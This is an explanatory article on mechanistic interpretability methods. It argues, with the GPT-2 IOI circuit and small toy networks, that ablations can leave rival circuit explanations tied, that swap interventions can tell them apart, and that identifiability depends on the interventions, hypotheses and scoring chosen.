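# When ablation cannot tell rival circuit explanations apart, and swap interventions can

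## What do ablations and swaps do to a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Anyone who has the network's weights can work through every calculation between input and output, but this usually doesn't explain why the network answers as it does. Researchers therefore look for a simpler algorithm that a person can follow. To test whether it faithfully describes what the network computes, they change a value inside the network while it runs and observe the output. An ablation removes one part's contribution, while a swap replaces it with the contribution the same part made on another input. The two operations are carried out in similar ways but support different conclusions.

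### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers, at each token's position. An activation is any of these intermediate values, computed for a particular input.

The residual stream is the running vector at each position that passes from layer to layer. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as a sum:

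new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is a sum over several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query, compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the matches into weights. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. MLP layers often transform features or retrieve stored facts. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the network's next token.

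Because each component's output is a separate term in a sum, an experimenter can replace one term with another and run the rest of the network from there.

### A circuit for finding the indirect object

A circuit is a subset of components and connections proposed as responsible for a behaviour. A mechanistic hypothesis also specifies which algorithm the network runs and which components carry the algorithm's intermediate values. For example, "these 26 heads do the task" is a claim about a circuit, while "these four heads mark the repeated name so that later heads avoid it" is part of a mechanistic hypothesis.

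Both kinds of claim appear in the field's standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild*. In it, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

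The algorithm they proposed has three steps: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They assigned each step to a class of heads.

- Duplicate Token heads work at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the stream.
- S-Inhibition heads (S for the subject, here John) work at the final token. They attend to the second "John" and write a signal that alters the queries of later heads, steering attention away from the repeated name. There are four of them, in layers 7 and 8.
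- Name Mover heads also work at the final token. They attend to the names in the sentence and copy whichever one they attend to into the output. With attention to John suppressed, they copy Mary. There are three, in layers 9 and 10.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and the other four classes feed, oppose or back up the ones above. The evidence for the copying step is fairly direct. Wang and colleagues computed what a Name Mover head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

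Researchers still use this circuit to try out their tools, although GPT-2 small is an old and very small model. Later work took the circuit as the reference answer for programs that search for circuits automatically, and a current interpretability benchmark includes the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to examine the prompts the model gets wrong. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) use the link from S-Inhibition heads to Name Movers to ask whether one head's measured effect still holds after another head changes.

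### Six ways to replace an activation

We write a(x) for the activation of a component on input x. Each intervention below runs the network on x, replaces a(x) with another value, and lets later components recompute (path patching holds some of them fixed). The interventions differ in the replacement value and in what the experimenter then examines.

| Intervention | What replaces a(x) | What the experimenter usually records |
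|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | How far performance falls |
| Mean ablation | The average of the activation over a reference set of inputs | How far performance falls |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), for a random x′ from a reference set | How far performance falls |
| Activation patching | a(x′), for an x′ that differs from x in a chosen respect | How far the output moves |
| Path patching | a(x′), but only where it enters chosen later components | How far the output moves |
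| Swap (interchange intervention) | a(d), for a chosen donor d | Whether the output is the one that the proposed algorithm predicts |

Zero ablation is the simplest and crudest kind of ablation. Zero has no special meaning for most components, and later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead.

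Mean ablation deletes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set determines what is deleted. The IOI paper averaged over prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, which is true of all of them and is most of what the circuit computes. The paper also averaged within each template separately, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

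Resample ablation replaces an activation with one from a single sampled prompt, while mean ablation replaces it with an average. A typical replacement prompt for indirect object identification (IOI) is "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats in this prompt, so the replacement activation carries no information about which name to exclude.

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the second input instead of drawing it at random. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the benefit with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A component might matter for this prompt because the text is English, because it states a fact about a place, or because the landmark is the Colosseum, and ablating the component will disturb the output in all three cases. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark,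 while patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language but keeps the landmark. The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Patching an activation from the intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether the component is necessary for it.

An ordinary patch reaches everything downstream. Path patching confines it to one route, and takes more work. For a sending head and a receiving component, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

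1. Run the network on the original and on the replacement input, and store all activations.
2. Run the original input again with the sender's activation taken from the replacement input and every other head frozen at its original value.
3. Record what the receiver would have computed in that run.
4. Run the original input a last time, with only the receiver set to the recorded value.

The result isolates the sender's influence on that receiver from any influence that passes through other heads. They traced the circuit this way, working backwards from the logits.

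The literature uses the names in the table less consistently than the table does. Heimersheim and Nanda treat "activation patching", "resample ablation" and "interchange intervention" as names for one technique. In *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) complain of the confusion and propose to keep "activation patch" as the broad term and "interchange intervention" for the specific operation in the table's last row.

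### What makes a swap different

The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the method gives the example of a network that takes in three numbers and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, holds the result at a site called L3, and then adds the third. The test runs the network on a base input, [1, 3, 5], and takes the replacement activation from a donor input, [4, 5, 6]. Without the swap, the network outputs 9 on the base and 15 on the donor. If the hypothesis is right, L3 holds 4 + 5 = 9 on the donor, so pasting L3's donor activation into the base run should give 9 + 5 = 14.

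Fourteen isn't the correct answer for either input. It is hard to get by accident, and other hypotheses about L3 predict different numbers. If L3 held only the first input, the same swap would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. If L3 held the finished sum, the swap would give 15.

Resample ablation is the same operation as a swap with a random donor, but the experimenter scores the result differently. In a resample ablation, the experimenter usually checks only whether the network still gives the base input's correct answer, and counts any other answer as damage. In a swap, the experimenter first works out which output the hypothesis implies for this base and donor, and counts any other output as a failure of the hypothesis. Even the base's own correct answer is a failure if the hypothesis implies a change. The donor in a swap can also be random, as long as someone computes the prediction. In the addition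 network, an ablation study would count 12, 14 and 15 as errors without distinguishing them.

Wang and colleagues ran both sorts of experiment on the S-Inhibition heads. Path patching with unrelated names lowered the logit difference, which showed that the heads matter. To learn what the heads write, they replaced the heads' outputs with activations from donor prompts. With the Mary and John prompt as the base, the donor is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the repeated name is Mary and its first occurrence is the first name in the sentence instead of the second. If the S-Inhibition heads mark which name not to copy, the Name Movers should now copy John instead of Mary. On average over such prompts, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one.

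Other donors separated two things that the heads might be writing, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred:

| Donor activations carry | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Each entry is the average logit difference after the replacement. Position has the larger effect, and the two effects roughly add. Wang and colleagues set p to 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and t to 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted name. They found that 2.31p + 0.99t fits the six numbers with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. A single figure for lost performance could not have provided this description. Wang and colleagues could not say exactly how the heads encode position, but the encoding seems to be relative, since lengthening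 the start of the sentence made no difference.

### Two scores

The simplest measure of an ablation's effect is the drop in performance, which is the full network's performance minus its performance with the component replaced. Barez and colleagues express this drop as a share of the full network's performance, 1 − (mean performance after ablation ÷ mean performance of the full network), and call it the component's necessity.

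Faithfulness turns the experiment round. The experimenter keeps the circuit, ablates everything outside it, and asks how much of the behaviour is left. For IOI the formula is

faithfulness = 100% × (average logit difference of the circuit) ÷ (average logit difference of the full network)

The 26-head circuit fell short of the full network's 3.56 by 0.46, which gives a faithfulness of 87%. Faithfulness can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the same circuit's score changes with the kind of ablation. More importantly here, the formula doesn't include an algorithm, so anyone can compute the faithfulness of a list of heads without knowing what each head does.

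Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) cannot do without one. It needs a network, an algorithm, and an alignment map, which says which activations stand for which variable of the algorithm. For each pair of base and donor, the experimenter performs the swap in the network and the matching swap in the algorithm, where the variable takes the value it had on the donor. Then

IIA = (pairs on which network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (pairs tested)

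When base and donor are always the same input, swaps change nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement between the network's answers and the algorithm's. Using different donors makes the test much stricter, and a network can perform its task perfectly without having perfect IIA for a given algorithm. Researchers have to sample swaps on a language model, but they can check all the relevant ones in a tiny system. Geiger and colleagues did this with a network they hand-built for a task with 81 possible inputs, checking 81² combinations of base and donor for one variable and 81³ when two variables each had their own donor.

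### Relevance and role

A fall in performance shows that a component matters, but not what it does. In the IOI experiments, path patching from prompts with unrelated names lowered the logit difference for both Name Mover heads and S-Inhibition heads, although on Wang and colleagues' account the first copy a name and the second mark a name to avoid. They told the two apart using attention patterns, tests of copying, and donor prompts chosen to carry a particular wrong signal. Geiger and colleagues attribute the limitation to the form of the experiment. As a causal model, an ablation study has an input, an output, and one variable for whether the component is intact or erased, but no variable for the content the component carried. Two researchers who agree that a head is indispensable can therefore both predict the fall, even if they give the head incompatible jobs.

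## How can one ablation result fit several incompatible explanations?

When two explanations fit the ablation results from a language model equally well, the reason might only be that nobody has run enough prompts. We can rule this out in a system small enough to work through by hand, because its builder knows the whole mechanism and can list every possible run. If two explanations still fit equally well, the problem is the ablation test itself.

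### Two pathways that each suffice

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives about the simplest possible example. A toy network takes one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X. The output Y is A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either component alone is enough to produce it.

The candidate circuits for this behaviour are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To score a candidate's faithfulness, we keep its components and set the rest to zero. Keeping only A gives Y = A = X, as in the full network. Keeping only B gives the same output, and keeping both changes nothing. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1. The other three circuits score perfectly, but they imply different answers about whether A matters and whether B does.

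A common way to break such ties is to prefer the smallest circuit. Here, that rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. No preference that treats the two components alike can break this remaining tie. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any argument for {A} is an equally good argument for {B}.

The table shows what happens when we set one component by hand. The column under each candidate gives the output it implies when we hold components outside the circuit at zero.

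| Run | Actual output | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 or 1, nothing changed | X | X | X | X |
| X = 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 |

Setting A to 1 while X is 0 is a swap, because A is 1 on the donor input X = 1. This swap changes the output to 1. If {B} were the whole circuit, A would have no influence and the output would stay at 0. The same swap on B rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}.

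If components A and B both deliver X, zeroing either one alone changes nothing, because the other still delivers it. An ablation study that records only lost performance therefore gives both an importance of zero, the same score as a component the network never uses.

The zeroing rows do provide some evidence against {A} and {B}. If {A} were the whole circuit, zeroing A should have forced the output to 0, and it didn't. An experimenter who wrote down that prediction beforehand could reject {A}, and could reject {B} in the same way, so part of the ambiguity comes from how the results are scored. But the zeroing results alone also fit an explanation that isn't in the table, in which X reaches the output by a third route and A and B do nothing. The swaps rule out that explanation too, because swapping a component that does nothing can't change Y.

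Philosophers call this overdetermination, where several causes are present and each is sufficient by itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so testing whether it would have broken without a given throw identifies neither as a cause. Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as removing activations from active ones. In the OR network, adding these injections corresponds to moving from the zeroing rows to the swap rows.

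It is less clear how often this happens in real networks. Mueller pointed out that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of parallel components more often add up, so removing one makes a noticeable difference. In an intermediate case, two neurons may each push a later neuron close to its maximum activation, so that removing one has very little effect even though both contribute.

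Automated circuit searches run into the OR problem as well. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built an OR gate from two attention heads in a one-layer transformer and tried three search programs on it:

- ACDC removes connections one at a time and makes a removal permanent if it does little harm. It kept one of the two heads, and which one depended on the order of the search.
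- EdgePruning learns a mask over all connections at once. It also kept one head, and which one depended on the mask's starting values.
- EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients while all the others stay intact. It found neither head.

These runs put ablated values into an intact run, which is the usual direction. When Chen and colleagues reversed the direction and restored intact values in an ablated run, all three programs found both heads. But the reversed direction failed on an AND gate, where both heads have to be active. ACDC and EdgePruning recovered only one head and EAP recovered none, while the programs found both in the usual direction. Heimersheim and Nanda had described the same asymmetry for hypothetical gates a year earlier.

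Chen and colleagues also prove that the tie is general. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every branch of each AND gate but only one branch of each OR gate, which can be any of its branches. A network with ten two-branch OR gates would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small and faithful circuits.

### When a patch flips the decision and no single ablation does

The components of the OR network are either on or off. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves a related result for components that add varying amounts to a running total, as they do in the residual stream.

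In this model, the network's decision is the sign of a score. Several components, which Khemais calls carriers, each add an amount to the score, and the amount depends on the input. Take a base input with a negative score and a donor input with a positive one. Then, for any single carrier:

change in the base's score from patching = (carrier's amount on the donor) − (its amount on the base)

change in the base's score from ablating = −(its amount on the base)

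The donor doesn't appear in the second formula. Patching measures how much the carrier differs between the two inputs, and ablation measures how much it happens to be adding on one of them. The first quantity can be large while the second is small, or the other way round. (Khemais's ablations edit the network's weights instead of its activations, but the paper shows that for a single component both routes give identical values everywhere in the network.)

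Khemais's numerical example works for two or more carriers. With two, we can let them make up the whole score. Each adds −0.5 on the base and 1 on the donor, so the base scores −1 and the donor scores 2.

| Intervention on the base run | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | Negative |
| Patch one carrier from the donor | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Positive |
| Ablate one carrier | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | Negative |
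| Ablate both carriers | 0 + 0 = 0 | Undecided |

An intervention has to add more than 1 to flip the decision. Patching either carrier adds 1.5, and ablating either carrier adds 0.5. A researcher who only ablated the carriers one at a time would correctly report that each carrier is dispensable, while one who only patched them would correctly report that each can flip the decision by itself.

The formulas also show that the ablation result can fit a plainly false explanation. If a carrier added −0.5 on every input, it would hold no information about which input the network was reading. Ablating it would still move the base from −1 to −0.5, as in the table, but patching it would change nothing. On this base, ablation therefore gives the same result for a carrier that distinguishes the two inputs and a constant one.

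Ablation can also make a constant carrier look more important than it is. If the carrier added −1.5 on every input and the rest of the network added 0.5 on the base, ablating the carrier would flip the base's decision, but patching in its value from another input would change nothing.

Khemais found a milder version of the disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values by their keys. A marker in the query shows whether the key appears plainly or in a disguised form that the network must first translate back. Patching the output of the first MLP layer between the two formats changed the top answer in 85% of cases and moved the score a median of 104% of the way to the donor's over 20 pairs. Ablating the weights at the same site left 57% of answers correct in the format that received the patch. The ablation therefore had an effect, but it made the site look much less decisive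 than the patch did. A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), compared the two operations on a circuit in a pretrained model, and their effect sizes differed by 0.224 to 0.852 in all five instances.

### Three jobs with the same accuracy

So far the question has been whether a component matters. Ablation can be less informative when researchers agree that it matters but disagree about what information it carries.

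Suppose a network receives two inputs, X and Z, each +1 or −1, and outputs their product XZ. All four input combinations are equally common. The output depends on a component C, and there are three rival explanations of what C does. C may carry X, which a later step multiplies by Z. It may carry Z, which a later step multiplies by X. Or it may carry the product XZ, which a later step only copies.

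| C carries | The later step computes | Output after zero or mean ablation | Accuracy after random resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | C × Z | 0 | 50% |
| Z | C × X | 0 | 50% |
| XZ | C | 0 | 50% |

Zero ablation sets C to 0, which makes the output 0 under all three accounts. The three accuracies are therefore equal, whether we count 0 as an error or as a coin toss. Mean ablation also sets C to 0 here, because X, Z and XZ all average 0, but this agreement between the two methods is specific to this example. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows that zero is a neutral replacement value only if it lies midway between the values the component takes on the two inputs under comparison, which is rarely the case for units that specialise in a task.

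No other constant distinguishes the three accounts any better. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with whichever constant damages the network least. Setting C to +1 makes the output Z, X or +1, depending on the account, and each equals XZ on exactly half of the inputs.

If C carries X, the output under resample ablation is right when the donor's X matches the base's, which is half the time. The same is true if C carries Z or the product instead.

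Now choose the donors. The base is X = 1, Z = 1, and its normal output is +1.

| C carries | Output with donor (−1, 1) | Output with donor (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | −1 |
| Z | +1 | −1 |
| XZ | −1 | +1 |

Every row is different, so two swaps are enough to tell the accounts apart. For example, if C carries Z, swapping in C from the donor (−1, 1) sets it to 1, because Z is 1 in that donor. The later step multiplies this by the base's X, which is also 1, so the output is +1. Swapping in C from the donor (−1, −1) sets it to −1, so the output is −1.

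One swap would not have been enough, because each donor that differs from the base separates only one account from the other two. The donor (−1, 1) separates the account on which C carries Z, (−1, −1) the one on which it carries the product, and (1, −1) the one on which it carries X. Any two of these donors together separate all three accounts, while a donor identical to the base separates none.

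Random donors would work equally well, as long as we compare each output with a prediction instead of only counting right answers. If the account in which C carries X is correct, it predicts the output for all 16 pairs of base and donor, giving an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The other two accounts each predict the output correctly for 8 pairs, an IIA of 50%.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses the same distinction in its standard for judging claims about how models explain their own answers. If a model's explanation depends on a certain cue, erasing the cue's direction in the activations should move the explanation away from the reading that fits the cue, but it could move to any other reading. Replacing the direction's value with the one it takes under a different cue should move the explanation towards the reading that fits the new cue, which is a much easier prediction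 to falsify.

The perfect tie depends on balanced inputs. If X were +1 three-quarters of the time, C would have a mean of 0.5 on the account where it carries X. Mean ablation would then leave that network right 75% of the time and still give an output of 0 on the other two accounts. So ablation accuracy sometimes separates rivals by chance, and an experimenter could skew the inputs on purpose to make this happen. Causal scrubbing, which resamples activations wherever a hypothesis implies that the change shouldn't matter, also depends on the task. The forum post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports that false hypotheses can pass because of how a task's inputs are distributed.

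### A component that only enables a later step

Mean ablation was no use against the three accounts of XZ. Against other rivals it works perfectly well.

Suppose the task is to output X, which is again +1 or −1 equally often. In one network, C carries X and the output copies C. In another, C is always 1 and the output is X × C. In this second network, C holds no information about the input. It works more like a power supply that a later step needs to run.

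| Intervention on C | C carries X | C is always 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Output 0 | Output 0 |
| Mean ablation | Output 0 | Output X, unchanged |
| Random resampling | Right 50% of the time | Right 100% of the time |
| Swap, base X = 1, donor X = −1 | −1 | +1 |

Zeroing destroys both networks equally. Mean ablation and random resampling can each distinguish them, without the experimenter choosing a donor or predicting an output. How weak a test is therefore depends on which explanations it has to distinguish. "We ablated it and performance collapsed" is hard to interpret until we know the kind of ablation and the rival explanations the experimenter had in mind.

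An enabling component's output is almost constant across inputs, so mean ablation, which keeps the constant part, barely changes it. Zero ablation removes the constant part too, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out for attention heads.

Real models contain components of this kind. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities with two answer options each, and selected 12 neurons that had strong effects under zero ablation. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Two further results might seem to confirm a real mechanism. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same 12 on ten new questions cut the margin by 24%.

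Then Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with the values they took on other capital questions, and the margin barely moved. Replacing them with an average over other questions had no effect either. The activations were nearly constant across questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Zeroing had removed a steady signal that the answer relied on, and nothing in the results suggests that the signal had to do with Paris or any other city.

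The comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because it only shows that these 12 matter more than most. Choosing neurons by the effect of zeroing them may even favour those with constant activations, since that effect depends on an activation's size, not on how much it varies. Yavuz limits the conclusion to the questions tested, and the same neurons' activations might well vary on a different task.

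In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) score a component by subtracting the effect of zeroing it from the effect of swapping it. A positive score means that swapping in the wrong content does more harm than zeroing the component, as one would expect if the component carries information. A negative score suggests that the computation needs the component to be present, regardless of its content.

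## What can each class of intervention identify in principle?

Extra prompts, however many, would not have separated the rival explanations in these small networks. Whether the rivals could be told apart depended on which interventions the experimenter ran, which rivals they considered, and how they scored the output. Changing any of these can make an ambiguous result decisive, or the reverse, so a definition of identifiability has to include all three.

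### The definition

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an interpretability task as a triple (μ, E, D):

- μ is a probability distribution over queries. A query is any well-defined question about the network, such as what it outputs on a given prompt when a given head's output is zero. The interventions that μ can draw make up the intervention class.
- E is the set of explanations that the researcher allows, for example all possible circuits.
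- D is a discrepancy measure, which gives the distance between an explanation's answer to a query and the network's actual answer.

The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk, ignoring symmetries that the researcher accepts in advance, such as a rotation of the activation space. If several incompatible explanations tie, they form an equivalence class, and the paper recommends reporting the whole class instead of one member.

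Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fits this scheme. If μ is uniform over swaps, and D is 0 when the outputs match and 1 when they don't, then the risk L is the share of swaps where the outputs differ, and IIA is 1 − L.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare the situation to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them, picking them up or weighing them, even repeatedly, but a magnet separates them at once.

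For the same reason, more data can't distinguish two explanations of a network that have the same L. Researchers usually can't compute L exactly, so they sample some queries and average the errors. A larger sample brings each explanation's estimate closer to L, so the two estimates approach the same number. If both explanations answer every query in μ correctly, they will have zero error on ten prompts and on ten million. A confidence interval around an IIA score therefore accounts for sampling error but doesn't rule out rival explanations.

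### Adding queries and adding hypotheses

Suppose that at least one explanation in E answers every query correctly. The lowest possible risk is then zero, and the best explanations are exactly the perfect ones. Call the set of them Z(μ). If a richer distribution μ′ includes every query in μ, then Z(μ′) is a subset of Z(μ). The proof takes two lines:

1. An explanation in Z(μ′) answers every query in μ′ correctly.
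2. Those queries include all the ones in μ, so the explanation is in Z(μ) too.

Adding queries can therefore shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. The probability with which μ draws each query doesn't affect this set, as long as it is above zero.

An extra query can create a tie when no explanation answers every query correctly. Suppose explanation P answers the only query correctly and explanation Q doesn't, so P is the unique best. If we add a second, equally likely query that Q gets right and P gets wrong, both have a risk of 1/2. Explanations of language models are almost never perfect (the 26-head IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 87%), so an extra query can reorder the candidates as well as eliminate some.

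Enlarging E has the opposite effect. The perfect explanations in a larger set include all the old ones, plus any new ones that also fit. A result can therefore stop being identifiable when somebody thinks of another hypothesis, and a researcher can make almost any result identifiable by leaving out the rivals that also fit. *Dead Salmons* asks researchers who use a short list of candidates to report it as an assumption, not a finding. Some restriction is unavoidable because two functions that agree on every tested state can differ arbitrarily everywhere else, so with no limit on E, no finite experiment would identify anything. Kadu and colleagues therefore fix the set of hypotheses before they compare experiments.

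### Five accounts of one component

To compare the intervention classes, we can extend the earlier example of the network that outputs XZ. A later step can read the component C and can also read X and Z directly. Here are five accounts of what happens:

| Account | C holds | The later step computes |
|---|---|---|
| Carries X | X | C × Z |
| Carries Z | Z | C × X |
| Carries the product | XZ | C |
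| Enabler | Always 1 | C × X × Z |
| Idle | Always 1 | X × Z |

Every account makes a definite prediction for every intervention on C, so we can work out which ones each class leaves merged.

| Intervention class | What an account must predict | Accounts that stay merged |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output observation | The output on each input | All five |
| Ablation of everything outside a circuit made of C, the direct routes and the later step | Whether the behaviour survives | All five |
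| Zero ablation of C | The output with C at 0 | Carries X, carries Z, carries the product, enabler |
| Resample ablation of C | The share of right answers | Carries X, carries Z, carries the product; also enabler and idle |
| Swaps at C | The output for each base and donor | Enabler and idle |
| Swaps and zero ablation of C | Both of the above | None |

**Input-output observation** cannot distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function. For example, LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions, fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behaviour, however different they are inside, and that its proponents count this as an advantage.

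**Ablating a circuit's complement** tests whether the circuit alone is enough. Each of the five accounts uses only C, the direct routes and the later step, so each predicts a perfect score. Testing a smaller circuit would separate some of them. If we also ablated the direct route from Z, the network would fail if C carries X and succeed if C carries Z. But a pass never shows what the parts of the surviving circuit do, and in the OR network two different circuits both passed. *Dead Salmons* models the standard faithfulness test as a single query for the full network's ordinary output. The ablation is used only to construct the candidate circuit, which must match that output. Any two circuits that reproduce the output therefore score the same, even if they imply different results for an intervention on the full network.

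**Ablating a single component** tests whether the output depends on it. Zeroing C leaves the output at XZ if C is idle and changes it to 0 on the other four accounts. Resampling C gives 50% accuracy on the three accounts where C carries information and 100% on the other two. Identifying C as the enabler therefore requires both tests, because zeroing rules out the idle account and resampling rules out the three information-carrying ones.

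**Swaps with random donors** will eventually cover all 16 pairs of base and donor. Together these pairs separate all the accounts except the enabler and the idle component, which can't be distinguished from each other. C is always 1 on both of those accounts, so replacing its value with a donor's changes nothing.

Enlarging E can add an account that swaps at C cannot distinguish from an existing one. Suppose that, on a sixth account, C holds both X and Z, and the later step multiplies them. Every swap at C then produces the donor's product, just as it would if C already held the product. The two accounts place the multiplication at different steps, yet both would have an IIA of 100%. Reading C's activations would separate them, because C takes four values on the sixth account and two on the other, but reading activations is a different kind of query from a swap.

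**Swaps with chosen donors** can't separate any accounts that the full set of random swaps can't, because random sampling could have drawn every chosen pair. A few badly chosen swaps may separate fewer. The advantage of choosing donors well is that fewer swaps are needed. The two donors that separated the three information carriers earlier also separate each of them from the enabler and the idle component.

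In a language model, choosing donors deliberately can save many more tests. Suppose only one pair in 1,000 distinguishes two accounts. A sample of 1,000 random pairs then has a 37% chance of missing every such pair, and the false account's true IIA is 99.9%. A researcher who knows where the accounts disagree can test them with one well-chosen donor, but this requires thinking of the rival account first. *Dead Salmons* notes that when backup pathways operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the accounts.

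### Which classes contain which

If one class of intervention contains another, the monotonicity result implies that the larger class can't do worse, at least when some explanation is perfect. This containment holds in four cases, though researchers often speak as if the classes formed a ranking from weak to strong.

- Swaps contain observation. If the base and the donor are the same input, the swap is just an ordinary run.
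- Swaps with predictions contain resample ablation. Anyone who has the actual output can work out whether it is right, but knowing that an output is wrong doesn't tell us which wrong output it was.
- Arbitrary settings of a component contain swaps. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show this for a strict standard on which an algorithm must stay consistent with the network whatever values the experimenter gives the components. Passing every swap is the same condition restricted to values that the network itself produces on some input, so it is a weaker achievement.
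- Ablating the complement of every possible circuit contains all single-component ablations, because some circuits leave out only one component. In practice this inclusion has little use. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and hence 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible circuits made of heads, of which a study tests a handful.

Although swaps are preferred to zero ablation and mean ablation, they don't include them as special cases. Often a component never takes the value zero, so no donor can supply that value in a swap. In the OR network, zeroing a component was equivalent to a swap because each component is 0 when the input is 0. The difference can matter, as in the enabler example, where zeroing C reveals a dependence that no swap at C could.

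Real neurons can behave like the enabler. Resampling the 12 neurons that Yavuz studied would not, by itself, have shown that the answer relied on them. Khemais proves that, for components that add to a running score, the quantities behind the patching and ablation effects don't bound each other without further assumptions.

Swaps are better than ablations at finding out what information a component carries, and most mechanistic hypotheses make claims about this. But each method can answer some questions that the other can't. Running both takes little extra work and can only help. The same is true of some pairs of patching designs, where each design detects a difference that the other misses.

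### A yes-or-no variable for "ablated"

Geiger and colleagues' causal model of an ablation study has three variables: the input, the output, and a variable that is 0 if the component is intact and 1 if the experimenter has ablated it. When this third variable is 0, the output is what the network normally produces, and when it is 1, the output follows some degraded behaviour that the researcher has specified, such as failing to caption pictures of dogs after the concept "dog" is removed.

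To apply this model to a network, we set the third variable to 0 if the component has the activation that the current input would normally give it, and to 1 otherwise. Replacing that activation with zero, an average, or a value from an unrelated prompt sets the variable to 1, and so does swapping in a donor activation that carries a specific wrong name. Since the variable has the same value for "no name" and "the wrong name", the model can't represent a hypothesis about which name the component carries.

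The same three-variable model covers tests of whole circuits, with the third variable recording whether the experimenter has cut the connections outside the circuit. Geiger and colleagues argue that it also covers causal scrubbing, which starts from a full hypothesized algorithm and replaces activations throughout the network. The replacements come from random donor inputs, but where the algorithm implies that a connection matters, the donor must give the relevant variable of the algorithm the same value as the original input does. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should not hurt performance.

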